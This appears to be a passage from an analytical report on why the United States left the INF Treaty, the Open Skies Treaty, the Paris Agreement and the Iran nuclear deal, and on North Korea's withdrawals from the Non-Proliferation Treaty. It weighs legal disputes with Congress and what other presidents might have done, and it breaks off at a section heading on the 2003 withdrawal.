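The European allies had wanted to keep the INF treaty. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers were still urging Russia to comply, and they said the alliance had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. After the United States left, NATO held Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end. FDD credits this unity partly to the years that the Obama and Trump administrations had spent trying to restore compliance. Obama's efforts had not changed Russia's behaviour, but they gave Trump a case for leaving that the allies already accepted.

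### Russia's moratorium

After the United States left the INF Treaty, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to reciprocate. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections of Russian bases in Kaliningrad and American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles, but it left the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month.

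Both countries were fielding new missiles by then. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for exercises, and in July 2025 troops equipped with it took part in exercises in Australia. Typhon can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from land and uses a variant of the launcher in Romania that Russia had complained about in Geneva. Russia first fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. On August 4, 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had vanished and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The announcement changed little for Russia, which had kept the 9M729 throughout.

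### Did the election end the INF Treaty?

Trump did not campaign on leaving the INF Treaty, and his administration spent its first year trying to save it. The wish to leave came from Bolton and others inside the government, after the same demands to Russia had failed for another year. George W. Bush, by contrast, had raised leaving the ABM Treaty while he was a candidate.

The INF Treaty was also in far worse condition than the ABM Treaty had been. By January 2017 only the United States was observing it, and every American attempt to bring Russia back into compliance had failed. Some American officials believed Russia was preparing to withdraw.

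If Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, she would probably have stayed in the INF treaty for some years. She had been Obama's secretary of state until early 2013 and would have inherited a policy that treated the treaty as worth keeping despite Russia's violation. Several analysts warned that leaving would free Russia from all remaining limits on these missiles, and a Democratic administration would have taken that warning seriously. But it is hard to imagine any president still observing the ban alone after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Clinton or a successor might then have suspended the treaty, which would have left a treaty to return to.

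The election therefore probably ended the treaty a few years sooner, and perhaps removed the chance that the United States would suspend it instead of leaving, but Russia's violation did more damage.

### Flights over each other's territory

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory. Soviet leaders rejected the idea as spying. George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and in 1992 he signed the Open Skies Treaty with Russia and a group of mostly European states. The treaty took effect in 2002 and had 34 members by 2020.

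Open Skies let each member make a number of unarmed flights over the others at short notice, using cameras of agreed types, and members could share the images. The treaty did not limit any weapons, but it let a government check for itself that a neighbour was not massing troops for an attack. In 2014 the United States and its allies used the flights to monitor the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

The United States had the least to gain from the Open Skies Treaty because it had the best satellites. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted in 1993 that the treaty would be of "marginal direct benefit to the United States" but recommended approval. European governments depended more on the flights and valued them highly. Sokov cites a count of 181 American flights over Russia and Belarus since 2002, against 77 Russian flights over the United States, which were about one in seven of Russia's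 flights.

### The disputes

Most American complaints concerned places where Russia restricted flights. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a 1,500-kilometre Polish flight in 2014 had disrupted civil aviation. It refused a flight over a large military exercise in September 2019, citing heavy air traffic. It also named an airfield in occupied Crimea as a refuelling stop, which other members could not use without seeming to accept that Crimea was Russian.

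The dispute over Georgia's territory began outside the Open Skies Treaty but disrupted its flights. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member. After 2008 Russia applied this rule along the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it had recognized as independent states. Western governments considered both regions part of Georgia, which was a member, so they held that the rule did not apply. Georgia in turn refused Russian flights, and the dispute stopped all flights under the treaty in 2018.

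Russia complained about American limits on flights over Alaska and Hawaii and about access to bases where its crews could rest. The State Department admitted that some of the disputed points were "matters of interpretation". Russia also made some concessions. It allowed flights along the Georgian border in 2018, though it restored the restriction the next year, and in February 2020 it let an American, Lithuanian and Estonian crew fly slightly more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

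Some American officers had a more basic objection. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was using the flights to collect detailed intelligence on American bases, ports and infrastructure. Critics of the exit replied that Russia's satellites took better pictures than its planes (The Strategist, *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign policy decay under Trump*, 2020). Sokov remarks that the Soviet Union made a similar objection in 1955.

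The dispute over Open Skies hardened gradually. Under Obama the State Department recorded "compliance concerns", though Sokov says that in 2016 it came close to alleging violations. From 2014 Congress regularly attached conditions to funding for the flights. The April 2018 compliance report, the first prepared entirely by Trump's officials, used the word "violations". A month later Mattis told Republican senator Deb Fischer that the treaty was still in the country's "best interests". He wanted to replace the old American aircraft, which were so unreliable that the United States had completed only 64 percent of its scheduled flights over Russia in 2017. Mattis resigned in December 2018, and by the autumn of 2019 newspapers were reporting that Trump had decided to leave.

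### The 120-day law

Neither house of Congress took a formal stand when Bush left the ABM Treaty, but this time Congress acted in advance. In 2019 the Democratic House passed a bill that would have denied money for any withdrawal unless officials made certain findings about Russia's conduct or American interests. The final law, part of the defence authorization act that Trump signed on December 20, 2019, was milder. It required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice to the treaty's other members, and to state that leaving was in the interests of national security and that the government had consulted the other members.

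When Trump signed the act, he said he would follow the requirement only as far as his constitutional powers allowed. On May 22, 2020, the secretaries made both statements to Congress and the administration sent the treaty notice. *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Shah, 2020) reported that Pompeo listed Russia's violations and said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020.

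Skipping the 120-day wait probably decided the outcome. If the administration had waited, it could not have given notice before September 19, and the exit would have taken effect on about March 19, 2021. Biden, who took office on January 20, could have cancelled the notice with a letter. Sokov doubts that Trump chose the date for this reason, since Trump expected to win reelection, but thinks some officials and congressional leaders may have wanted an exit that no successor could easily undo.

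The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on constitutional questions, made the legal case for ignoring the law. It gave its advice before the notice of withdrawal went out and explained its reasoning in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (September 22, 2020). The department released the full opinion in December, after the exit was final, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*.

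The lawyers based their argument on the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president. They argued that carrying out a treaty includes using its exit clause, and that giving notice is an act of diplomacy, in which only the president speaks for the country. They rejected a reading that might have avoided a conflict with the Constitution, under which the law merely asked the two secretaries to do their best. Presidents must see that their subordinates obey the law, so the requirement in practice bound Trump too.

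Their main precedent was *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace, because the law contradicted the president's policy on who governed the city. The lawyers reasoned that Congress likewise could not delay a president's message about a treaty, and that the waiting-period law was not an exercise of Congress's own powers over war, commerce or domestic law. They advised Trump to observe the waiting period as a courtesy where feasible, but he decided that waiting would harm national security.

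The opinion's weak point is its analogy with *Zivotofsky*. That case concerned the power to recognize foreign states, which the Court found Congress did not share. The Constitution, by contrast, gives the Senate an explicit part in making treaties. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, Justice Powell had found that Congress had taken no formal stand. The 2019 law was such a stand, though only about timing, and no court ruled on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* notes that the 2023 law on leaving NATO conflicts more sharply with the opinion.

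### Biden stays out

Biden quickly extended New START and opened talks on reviving the Iran nuclear deal, so he was willing to pursue arms control. In February 2021, his State Department said it was studying whether to rejoin Open Skies. By then Russia had announced that it would leave too. Russia had asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images with the United States, which would otherwise have kept seeing Russia through its allies' flights without allowing flights over its own territory.

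On March 31 the State Department warned allies that rejoining a treaty that Russia kept violating would "send the wrong message". It acknowledged that the Open Skies violations were "not of the same magnitude" as the INF breach but described both as part of one pattern, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Puts Open Skies Withdrawal Process Into Motion*. On May 27 Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman told Moscow that the decision not to rejoin was final. The department said that Russia had done nothing to return to compliance and that its recent actions towards Ukraine were not those of "a partner committed to confidence-building", RFE/RL (2021) reported. Russia had massed troops near the Ukrainian border that spring.

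The lower house of Russia's parliament had voted to leave the previous week, though until then both governments had said they could still save the treaty, according to the Associated Press' *US tells Russia it won’t rejoin Open Skies arms control pact*. Putin signed the law in June, and Russia had left by December. The Kremlin blamed the American exit for upsetting the balance of interests among the members, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*.

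Sokov offers another possible explanation for Biden's choice, that he thought returning would be too politically damaging and wanted to use his influence elsewhere. Both explanations may be true. Republicans opposed the treaty, it was of little use to American intelligence, and defending it would have meant defending Russia's record of compliance.

Had Clinton won in 2016, she would almost certainly have kept the United States in Open Skies through 2020, even though Biden later refused to rejoin. Staying required no decision from a new president, while returning required one that his opponents would have attacked. The treaty was in trouble under Obama, but its flights continued, and its members had lived with similar disputes for years. Trump had not campaigned on leaving either Open Skies or the INF Treaty. Once in office, his officials came to favour leaving Open Skies, after its main defender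 in the cabinet had gone. The change of government mattered more to the American exit from Open Skies than to the exits from the ABM and INF treaties, because a president otherwise faced little pressure to leave Open Skies.

### Why returning is harder than leaving

An American president can leave a treaty by giving six months' written notice, but a successor can rejoin only if the treaty still exists. The INF Treaty had two parties, so the American exit ended it. Restoring the ban would mean negotiating a new agreement with Russia, and both countries would have to give up missiles they have since built. The Open Skies Treaty continued after the United States left, but once Russia had left too, rejoining offered the United States little because NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another.

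A new treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. With 50 Democratic senators in 2021, Biden would have needed 17 Republicans. Legal scholars disagreed about whether he had to ask the Senate again to rejoin Open Skies. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) and *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty* (2021) that the Senate's 1993 approval still stood. Nobody had revoked it, and presidents have ratified treaties years after the Senate's vote. The United States had also left and rejoined UNESCO and the International Labour Organization without a new vote, although Congress had approved those two by ordinary legislation. She warned that if presidents can leave a treaty on their own but need a new Senate vote to return, one president can permanently undo what a two-thirds majority approved.

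Stephen Rademaker, assistant secretary of state for arms control under George W. Bush, held in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (2021) that the Senate's approval of a treaty lets a president join it only once. If approval lasted indefinitely, he argued, a president could revive the 1955 defence treaty with Taiwan and commit the country to a possible war with China based on a Senate vote from the Eisenhower years. Galbraith replied that a president who can unilaterally leave almost any treaty but not rejoin it is more dangerous than one who can also rejoin a few.

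Rademaker also examined the other routes. Congress could authorize the return by ordinary law, but that would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, and senators guard their power over treaties. Biden could declare Trump's notice void because it broke the 120-day law, but that would look to other governments like a president changing his mind after the exit had taken effect, and it would commit the executive branch to obeying similar laws in future. Biden tried none of these routes, so the question remains open.

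A country can also lose the equipment it needs to carry out a treaty. The United States flew its Open Skies missions in ageing OC-135 aircraft that still used film cameras, and Pompeo had announced that the government would not re-equip them. A president who wanted to rejoin the treaty would have needed money for planes and sensors as well as votes.

The United States faced none of these obstacles in returning to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Obama had joined it in 2016 by executive act, without a Senate vote. The other members stayed when the United States left, and no equipment had to be rebuilt. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but members could not give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden signed the papers to return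 on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again on February 19, 2021, after a little over three months out.

The United States' return to the Paris Agreement lasted less than five years. Trump ordered a second exit on January 20, 2025. The three-year bar on giving notice had expired under Biden, so only the one-year wait applied, and the United States left in January 2026. Because the notice went out in the first weeks of Trump's term, the exit took effect before a successor could cancel it.

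## Why did the Iran nuclear deal not survive the first change of president?

Barack Obama brought the United States into both the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump took it out of both. The first Paris exit took Trump more than three years. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal had no exit clause or notice period. On May 8, 2018, less than sixteen months into his first term, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and immediately signed the order, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

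### The bargain of 2015

Iran agreed to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on July 14, 2015, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The powers had been negotiating with Iran since 2006, but made real progress only after a change of government in Tehran, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013. The deal ended because of a later change of government in Washington.

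Most of the deal concerned uranium enrichment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In January 2014 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for as many as eight bombs if enriched further, and it would have needed two or three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for the first. The negotiators wanted to lengthen that time to a year for at least a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*.

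| What the deal covered | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow, a second enrichment site | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Natanz, the main enrichment site | Daily access for inspectors | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts and factories | Inspectors' checks | 20 years |
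| Uranium mills | Inspectors' monitoring | 25 years |
| Work on designing a nuclear weapon | Banned | No end date |

Iran also shipped enriched uranium to Russia and disabled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. It kept its surplus centrifuges in monitored storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked all this and could ask to visit sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran objected, the dispute had to be settled within 24 days.

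In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions on January 16, 2016. Congress had written the main American sanctions into law but let the president waive them, and Obama did so. The deal did not require the president to ask Congress to repeal those laws until October 2023. Before then, Iran's relief from those sanctions depended on whoever was president continuing to sign the waivers.

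The negotiators guarded more carefully against Iranian cheating than against an American exit. Under a procedure called snapback, a participant dissatisfied with Iran's answer to a complaint could take the matter to the Security Council, which would then have to pass a resolution to keep the UN sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and bring the old sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. If the United States left the deal, Iran could only stop carrying out its own commitments.

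### Why Obama did not ask for a treaty

Secretary of State John Kerry told a House hearing on July 28, 2015, that the deal was not a treaty "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". Groves (2015), in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*, quoted this as an admission that Obama had chosen a non-treaty form for convenience. But Kerry was right about the numbers, since Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats and Obama would have needed at least 21 of their votes to reach the two-thirds majority a treaty requires.

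At the same hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said the deal might be "at most morally binding on this administration". In November the State Department confirmed in a letter to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The department described it as a political commitment whose success would depend on verification and on America's ability to restore sanctions. In *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, the lawyer Matthew Weybrecht (2015) concluded that Obama had used discretion that Congress gave to every president, so his successor could use it to reverse course. Trump did so after Pompeo had become his secretary of state.

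The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal six days after the negotiators finished it and attached the full text. Some parts of the resolution, including the terms for ending and restoring UN sanctions, bound UN members, but it did not oblige the United States to lift its own sanctions. The endorsement made leaving the deal more awkward diplomatically but no harder under American law.

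### The senators' letter and the review law

In March 2015, while the talks were still under way, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. They wrote that a deal without Congress's approval would be an agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". They also wrote that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain in office.

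Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking the deal would be "a blatant violation of international law" (Henry Rome, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*, 2015). The State Department's letter to Pompeo later showed that the senators had the stronger legal argument. But they also implied that a vote in Congress would have made the deal safe, which is doubtful because the Senate's approval did not protect the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties. Under a treaty, Iran could have expected a notice period and some Republican senators who would defend their votes for it, but there were no such senators in 2015.

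Bob Corker, one of seven Republican senators who did not sign Tom Cotton's open letter to Iran's leaders, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and was promoting a bill that became the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015. The act gave Congress time to examine the deal, in the end 60 days, during which Obama could not waive the sanctions. Whereas 34 senators are enough to defeat a treaty, under the act 34 were enough to save the deal, because Congress could stop it only by passing a resolution of disapproval and then overriding Obama's veto by two thirds in each house.

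In September, 42 Democratic senators blocked a vote on the resolution of disapproval, so Obama did not need to veto it. The other 58 senators had voted to end debate, and the House rejected a bill approving the deal by 269 votes to 162. The deal therefore took effect with majorities in both houses on record against it.

Corker's law remained in force after Congress finished reviewing the deal, so the next president also had to certify to Congress every 90 days that Iran was complying. If he did not, Congress could restore the sanctions through a fast procedure.

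### Trump leaves

In March 2016 Trump told the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobby group, that his "number one priority" was to dismantle the deal. In the same speech he promised "at the very least" to enforce it (Trump, 2016, *Remarks at the AIPAC Policy Conference in Washington, DC*), and at other times in the campaign he spoke of renegotiating it. His main complaint was that Iran could obey every rule and still get a bomb by "running out the clock".

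Trump moved slowly at first. His administration certified Iran's compliance in April and July 2017, and his defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told senators that October that staying in the deal was in the US interest. On October 13 Trump refused to certify again. His administration argued that Iran had done too little to justify the sanctions relief, though it did not allege a breach. Congress then had 60 days to restore the sanctions through an expedited process, but it did not act, even though Republicans controlled both houses. Many of the same members had called the deal a disaster two years earlier, but they evidently preferred to leave the decision to the president.

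In January 2018 Trump said he would not waive the sanctions again unless European governments agreed to fix the deal. He wanted wider inspections, permanent limits and penalties for missile tests. Months of talks with Britain, France and Germany did not satisfy him. By May he had replaced Secretary of State Rex Tillerson with Pompeo, and Bolton had joined the White House.

The inspectors' findings did not support Trump's case for leaving the deal. Iran's stock of heavy water, used in reactors like the one at Arak, twice exceeded 130 tonnes in 2016, but Iran exported the surplus both times. Iran Watch's *Iran is Implementing Nuclear-related JCPOA Commitments, Director General Amano Tells IAEA Board* (2018) reports that Yukiya Amano, head of the IAEA, confirmed Iran's compliance on March 5. Pompeo told senators in April that he had seen no evidence that Iran was violating the deal.

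About a week before the US withdrew, Israel published documents from an Iranian archive on past weapons research, and Trump called them "definitive proof" that Iran's peaceful intentions were a lie. The IAEA had already concluded in December 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that it had no credible sign of such work after 2009. The archive was good evidence that Iran had lied about its past work, but it did not show that Iran was breaking the deal.

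Trump justified leaving the deal by objecting to its terms rather than by relying on a breach by Iran. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018), he said that "even if Iran fully complies" it could soon be close to a bomb, and objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He also said, "When I make promises, I keep them," referring to his own promises rather than Obama's.

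The renewed sanctions took effect after 90 and 180 days, which gave foreign companies time to wind up their business in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump Withdraws From ‘Defective’ Iran Deal* (2018). Foreign companies that traded with Iran also risked penalties under the sanctions, so large European firms left even though their governments were still in the deal. The other parties could keep the agreement formally in force, but they could not deliver much of what Iran had bargained for.

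### Iran's breaches and the failed return

For more than a year Iran stayed within the main limits while pressing the Europeans to make up its losses. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level. It began enriching at Fordow that November and abandoned the limit on centrifuge numbers in January 2020. A year later it was enriching to 20 percent, and in February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra inspections. By April it had reached 60 percent. Iranian officials argued that the deal itself allowed them to cut back their commitments if others did not meet theirs.

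Joe Biden had promised to return to the deal. He could have reissued the waivers on his first day, much as he rejoined the Paris Agreement. But he wanted Iran to reverse its breaches first, and Iran wanted the sanctions lifted first. Indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. In June Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, to succeed Rouhani, and the talks stopped until late November.

Iran now wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. Biden's officials replied that they could not give one because the deal was only a political commitment, and a treaty had no realistic chance in the Senate. Even a smaller change to the terms could have triggered a new congressional review of the whole deal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S. Return to Iran Nuclear* pointed out.

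The negotiators looked for substitutes. One would have given foreign companies a protected period to finish their contracts if the United States left again. Another would have let Iran keep its advanced centrifuges in sealed storage so that it could restart quickly. Neither would have stopped a president from leaving, but both would have made leaving less attractive or slowed its effects.

The two sides came close to an agreement in August 2022. Iran then insisted that the IAEA drop an inquiry into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. By the autumn, Iran's crackdown on protesters and its supply of drones to Russia had made any agreement much harder for Biden to defend. The missing guarantee was a serious obstacle, though probably not the only one. The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) reports that Rouhani's allies also blame Iranian hardliners for obstructing the talks.

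### Snapback, termination and war

Trump's first administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, claiming that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Nearly all the other members of the Security Council answered that a country could not leave the deal and then use its procedures. The decision remained with the three European governments, which waited five more years before triggering snapback.

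Britain, France and Germany had until October 18, 2025, the deal's termination date, to use snapback. Trump, back in office, held five rounds of talks with Iran that spring. A sixth was due in June, but Israel attacked Iran before it took place, and the United States joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The three European countries invoked snapback on August 28, and the UN sanctions returned on September 27, according to Legis1, a political news service summarizing congressional research.

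The snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions worked as designed, since Russia and China could not block it. They still rejected the result and joined Iran in arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. Had the deal survived, the Security Council's special role would have ended on October 18, 2025, while the 3.67 percent limit on uranium enrichment would have run for another five years. In Digital Journal's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called that termination date "relatively meaningless" after snapback.

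In January 2026 Trump said a "massive armada" was heading for Iran and told it to make a deal or face strikes. A new war began the next month. According to Legis1, a memorandum of understanding from June 2026 does not settle what inspections Iran must accept or whether the IAEA will regain access to the sites bombed in 2025. Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though some of its politicians want to leave.

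### Would another president have stayed?

Even before he took office, Trump wanted to end the deal. He wavered over how to do it, and advisers who wanted to stay in the deal delayed him for a year, but he never stopped opposing it. By contrast, his administration at first tried to save the INF Treaty.

The deal was not failing under Obama. Both sides had carried out their main commitments, and the heavy-water problems were small and quickly solved. But Obama never had a majority for the deal in Congress, and everyone involved knew it.

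Hillary Clinton would almost certainly have stayed in the deal. She had backed it as a candidate and, as secretary of state, had overseen the first secret contacts with Iran. Several of Trump's Republican rivals would probably have left. Marco Rubio and others vowed to repudiate the deal, though Jeb Bush declined to promise to tear it up on his first day. So the change of party probably mattered more than Trump himself. This is the clearest case of a change of government causing an American exit, because the only new pressure on the deal in 2018 was the new president. In the ABM case, Al Gore would have faced the same obstacle as George W. Bush, and in the INF case Russia was already cheating.

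Even under Clinton, the deal might not have lasted. In October 2023 her administration, or a successor's, would have had to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions, and Congress could have refused. Some limits on centrifuges would have ended soon afterwards. But a refusal would have come at least five years after Trump's withdrawal, when Iran would still have held no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

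Opponents of the deal argue that it was unsound even before the election because it was weak, temporary and never had the country's backing. The deal did leave out missiles and armed groups, and the 24-day procedure gave Iran time to hide small-scale work. But Trump exaggerated when he claimed that Iran received 150 billion dollars. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told the July 2015 hearing that Iran could use about 56 billion. Steven Miller, an arms control scholar at Harvard whom Carnegie quotes, holds that no state had ever willingly accepted as many constraints or as much inspection.

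The complaint about end dates was fair, since Iran could have built up a large enrichment industry in the 2030s, but it was a poor reason to leave in 2018, when the limits still had eight to thirteen years to run. That April, Trump's own State Department had reported that Iran's adherence would hinder a weapons programme even after those limits expired. Supporters of the exit expected sanctions to force Iran into a stricter agreement. They note that Iran took its biggest steps in uranium enrichment, to 20 and 60 percent, after Trump had lost the 2020 election, and blame Biden for easing the pressure. But Iran had already breached the main limits while Trump's sanctions were in full force, and it offered no better deal before he left office.

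The opponents' best argument is that the deal lacked domestic support, which explains why an election was enough to undo it. Weybrecht wrote in 2015 that Obama and his lawyers had designed the deal to get around Congress, knowing that it would not bind the next president. Obama's defenders can reply that the alternative was no deal, and that about three and a half years of limits were better than none.

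### What each side concluded about American promises

Khamenei had doubted from the start that the United States would keep its word, citing a long list of broken promises since 1979, but he allowed the deal under public pressure. He later said that the US withdrawal had proved him right. Iranian hardliners went further, arguing that the United States had broken the deal and still been able to punish Iran, which had kept it. Rouhani's camp instead says that the deal gave Iran ten years, in which it built up its missiles and drones, and that hardliners helped to ruin it, at a cost the camp puts at a trillion dollars.

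The Iranians have solid evidence on the central point, because inspectors certified their compliance until the United States withdrew. That evidence supports a narrower claim than Khamenei's, namely that an American president's promise is safe only while his party holds the White House or the other party accepts it. The senators had told Iran the same thing in 2015. Iran's own record is also flawed, since it had built the Natanz plant in secret and in 2006 stopped observing the stricter inspection rules it had accepted in 2003.

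American opponents of the deal distrusted Iran because of that record and the archive Israel had published. They did not think leaving had damaged American credibility, because they believed Obama had never been entitled to commit the country to the deal. After failing to shield their companies from American sanctions, the European governments seem to have concluded that their own promises to Iran were worth little without Washington's.

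In 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that a future president would not leave a new deal. By October 2025, after the strikes that June in the middle of negotiations, it wanted a guarantee that the United States would not attack during talks instead.

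## Did a change of leader take North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could one take Iran out?

Each of the four American withdrawals came under a president who had inherited the agreement and had been in office for less than four years. Kim Jong Il, by contrast, had ruled North Korea for more than eight years when his government announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003. The more recent change of government was in the United States, where George W. Bush had been president for almost two years. Iran has had a new supreme leader since March 2026, and at least ten withdrawal bills are before its parliament, but the country was still a member of the treaty in early December 2026.

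### What members give and get

The NPT took effect in March 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to keep their nuclear weapons but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members give up the right to acquire such weapons and accept IAEA inspections in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 members, or 191 with North Korea. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

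Many members think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting the disarmament commitment, since New START has expired, China is expanding its arsenal and France has announced an increase. A government that wants to leave can therefore always say that others broke their commitments first. But the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, without a vote, so a government can leave only by invoking the supreme-interests clause and giving three months' notice.

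### North Korea joins late and inspectors find a discrepancy

North Korea joined on December 12, 1985, under Kim Il Sung. The Soviet Union reportedly made this a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors, which it never delivered, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's official history. (DPRK is short for North Korea's official name.)

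A new member has 18 months to bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force. North Korea took more than six years, and meanwhile set political conditions for accepting one. Its declaration of nuclear material in May 1992 listed a working reactor it had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, and a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. One of the unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

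North Korea also showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' laboratory analysis pointed to several operations, so there had to be more plutonium, though they could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms. American satellite images then revealed two undeclared buildings of a kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to try to disguise them. Samples of the waste would have helped to settle how much plutonium North Korea had separated, but it refused access, saying the buildings were military.

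### The withdrawal of 1993

On February 25, 1993, the IAEA's board backed a formal demand for a "special inspection" of the two buildings. On March 12, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply with its inspection agreement, and China and Pakistan abstained.

The United States meanwhile opened direct talks with North Korea. On June 11, one day before the notice would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal. The two governments issued a joint statement of principles that included "assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons" (Los Angeles Times, 1993). North Korea accepted normal inspections at the seven sites it had declared, but not at the two it had hidden.

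Kim Il Sung took North Korea into the treaty, and under him the country came within a day of leaving it. His son and chosen heir, Kim Jong Il, already commanded the army, so it is hard to say which of them made the decision, but the attempt came before any change of leader.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea went on obstructing the inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its working reactor so hastily that the inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had made, and in June it left the IAEA. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. Former US president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and came back with an offer from Kim Il Sung to halt the programme in return for concessions.

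Kim Il Sung died on July 8, 1994. The talks begun under him with the United States resumed within a month under his son, Kim Jong Il, and the two countries signed the Agreed Framework on October 21.

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States organized a consortium to supply two modern power reactors, which would cost about 4 billion dollars, paid mostly by South Korea and Japan. It also arranged fuel oil deliveries until the reactors were ready, which was planned for 2003. North Korea promised to stay in the NPT, but it did not have to open the hidden sites until the consortium was about to deliver the reactors' key nuclear parts. Fischer expected it to take at least five to seven years to reach that point.

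American critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing something it had already promised not to do. Fischer remarks that none of them seemed able to offer a credible alternative. Bill Clinton never submitted the Agreed Framework to the Senate, so his successor was free to abandon it, a weakness the Iran nuclear deal later shared. North Korea was still legally bound by the NPT, but its plutonium stayed frozen because of a promise between two governments.

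### Bush, enrichment and the withdrawal of 2003

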